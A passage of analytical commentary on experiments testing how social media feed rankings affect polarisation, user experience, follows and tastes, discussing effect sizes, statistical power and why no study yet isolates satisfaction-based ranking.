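In the 2020 studies, ranking changes typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. We calculate that a simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Small studies would usually miss such an effect unless they can adjust for people's answers at the start of the study.

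Stray and colleagues did adjust for this, and found an average effect of 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combines the warmth ratings with comfort about having friends in the other party. They note that the gap between the parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so a reduction of 1.5 points equals about two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because a gap of 50 points would shrink only to 48.5.

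The result is also less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. It was significant at the 5% level, but the researchers had registered ten primary outcomes. All five alternative rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which is reassuring, but they were compared with the same control group, so they aren't five independent confirmations. Only two had a significant effect on their own: the ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered outrage, and the one that added news. Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded the study of the first, which uses classifiers that Jigsaw makes.

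Experiments on purpose-built platforms give mixed results. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and others that found short exposure to one-sided YouTube recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* ("SoMe" is short for social media) reports an experiment comparing rankings designed for better discussion with random and engagement-based ones. A "bridging" ranking, designed to find common ground, brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. An "intelligence" ranking made people's factual judgments more accurate. It is unclear how well these results apply to the feeds people use every day.

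### Less hostility, worse experience

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also asked people about their recent experiences on the platforms, using four questions from an existing survey. On average, people with the alternative feeds reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation the most, by 0.044, and also worsened reported experiences the most, by 0.068. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that negative news may upset people and that the added articles may have displaced posts from friends and pages that people valued.

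A company that judged its feed by satisfaction would have rejected that ranking. The ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered outrage reduced polarisation by almost as much, without a significant effect on users' experiences. So a platform can reduce hostility without annoying people, but it can't assume that the feed people rate highest will do so. In the Twitter study, the feed people said they wanted did no better than the algorithm at improving how they felt about their opponents.

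The effects on use varied by platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The gain on X was small, but it shows that X's own ranking wasn't maximizing the time these users spent there. Milli and colleagues report that in Piccardi's experiment, moving hostile posts down didn't reduce how much people liked and shared.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

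Gauthier and colleagues provide the best evidence that an ordinary feed changes people's views. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. People were assigned to feeds at random, so the ranking is the likely cause and these are induced changes in the sense used here.

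People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed didn't become less conservative. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people follow, and people keep following those accounts after they turn it off. The algorithm showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People whom the researchers switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and conservative accounts supplied about 24% of the posts in their chronological feeds, compared with 15% for people who had stayed off the algorithm.

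This may explain why Guess and colleagues found no significant change in attitudes. Their participants had probably used ranked feeds for years, so the experiment measured whether three months without the algorithm could undo its influence. A test that adds predicted satisfaction to an existing feed would face the same problem, because the new ranking would still draw on accounts people followed under the old one.

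The difference may also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and used X more. It remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on these characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and the effects came mainly from Republicans and independents. The results also come from one platform in one summer, under an owner with strong political views.

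### From weeks to years

Suppose a ranking moves people's views by 0.03 standard deviations in seven weeks. A seven-week experiment can't show whether that is the whole effect or whether it will keep growing. If it is the whole effect, the difference will still be 0.03 after five years. If every further seven weeks adds the same amount, the difference will be about 1.1, a very large change.

Stray and colleagues argue that they measured something close to the full effect, because users generally take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform's algorithm. That estimate comes from industry experience with how users respond, and political attitudes may take longer to change. Technical delays made three of the five rankings start later than the others, so many participants had less than six months of exposure when they took the final survey in January 2025.

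An experiment on a few thousand people also can't show how publishers and politicians would respond. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted their rankings, since creators would have a reason to be more constructive. That is plausible, but Facebook expected its points system to encourage friendly conversation, and some parties and publishers responded with more attacks. Nobody knows how creators would respond to a feed that put much more weight on predicted satisfaction.

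A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed contains many diet videos. A 2021 paper describes a change to YouTube's recommender meant to reduce the "unhealthy" content watched by the 5% of users who saw the most of it. The problem would barely have shown up in an average across all users.

Ranking accounts for only part of a platform's effect on people. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. If leaving a platform changes people but altering its ranking doesn't, the cause may be what people post, whom they follow or how long they spend there.

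### Political views and tastes in content

These experiments mostly asked people about politics, but a feed can change what people enjoy without affecting their politics. For example, a football fan might come to prefer clips of people raging about referees while feeling the same about each party and holding the same views on immigration, so none of the measures in the table above would change. Conversely, somebody might change their mind about a war because of a few persuasive posts and still want the same mixture of football, cooking and news.

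The closest thing to a measure of taste in these studies is whom people chose to follow on X. The algorithm showed people 21% more posts from entertainment accounts, but those who switched to it didn't shift significantly towards following such accounts. This is only mild evidence against a broad change in tastes over seven weeks, because people can enjoy entertainers' posts in a ranked feed without following them. It also doesn't show whether people would now rate the same entertainment posts higher than before.

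Tastes probably matter more than party loyalty for satisfaction-based ranking, because most videos aren't about politics. A null result on polarisation is therefore weak evidence that this ranking doesn't change people's preferences.

### Why none of these tests isolates satisfaction

None of these experiments isolates the effect of ranking a feed by surveyed satisfaction. Switching to a chronological feed removes engagement predictions and any satisfaction signals together, so a difference could come from either. Turning X's algorithm on adds both together, which creates the same problem. The prosocial rankings selected posts that were constructive, surprising or reliable, according to language models and lists of news sources, and users rated the results slightly worse than the ordinary feeds. Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what people said they wanted, but only after the survey was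 over, so nobody used the resulting feed.

Facebook's "worth your time" test put predicted satisfaction into a live feed, but its known result concerns views of misinformation, and a 15-day test would be too short to measure much change in taste. The missing experiment would combine a survey-based ranking like that one with the attitude surveys from the academic studies and questions about tastes.

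Outside researchers could do some of this without a platform's permission. Stray and colleagues' extension already reorders feeds, and it inserted one survey question a week. But 9,386 people answering one question a week would produce at most about 1,300 answers a day, fewer than the thousands Meta collects daily for Reels alone. The extension also can't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. A platform already has the predictions, users and holdouts, so it would need to add little more than the survey questions.
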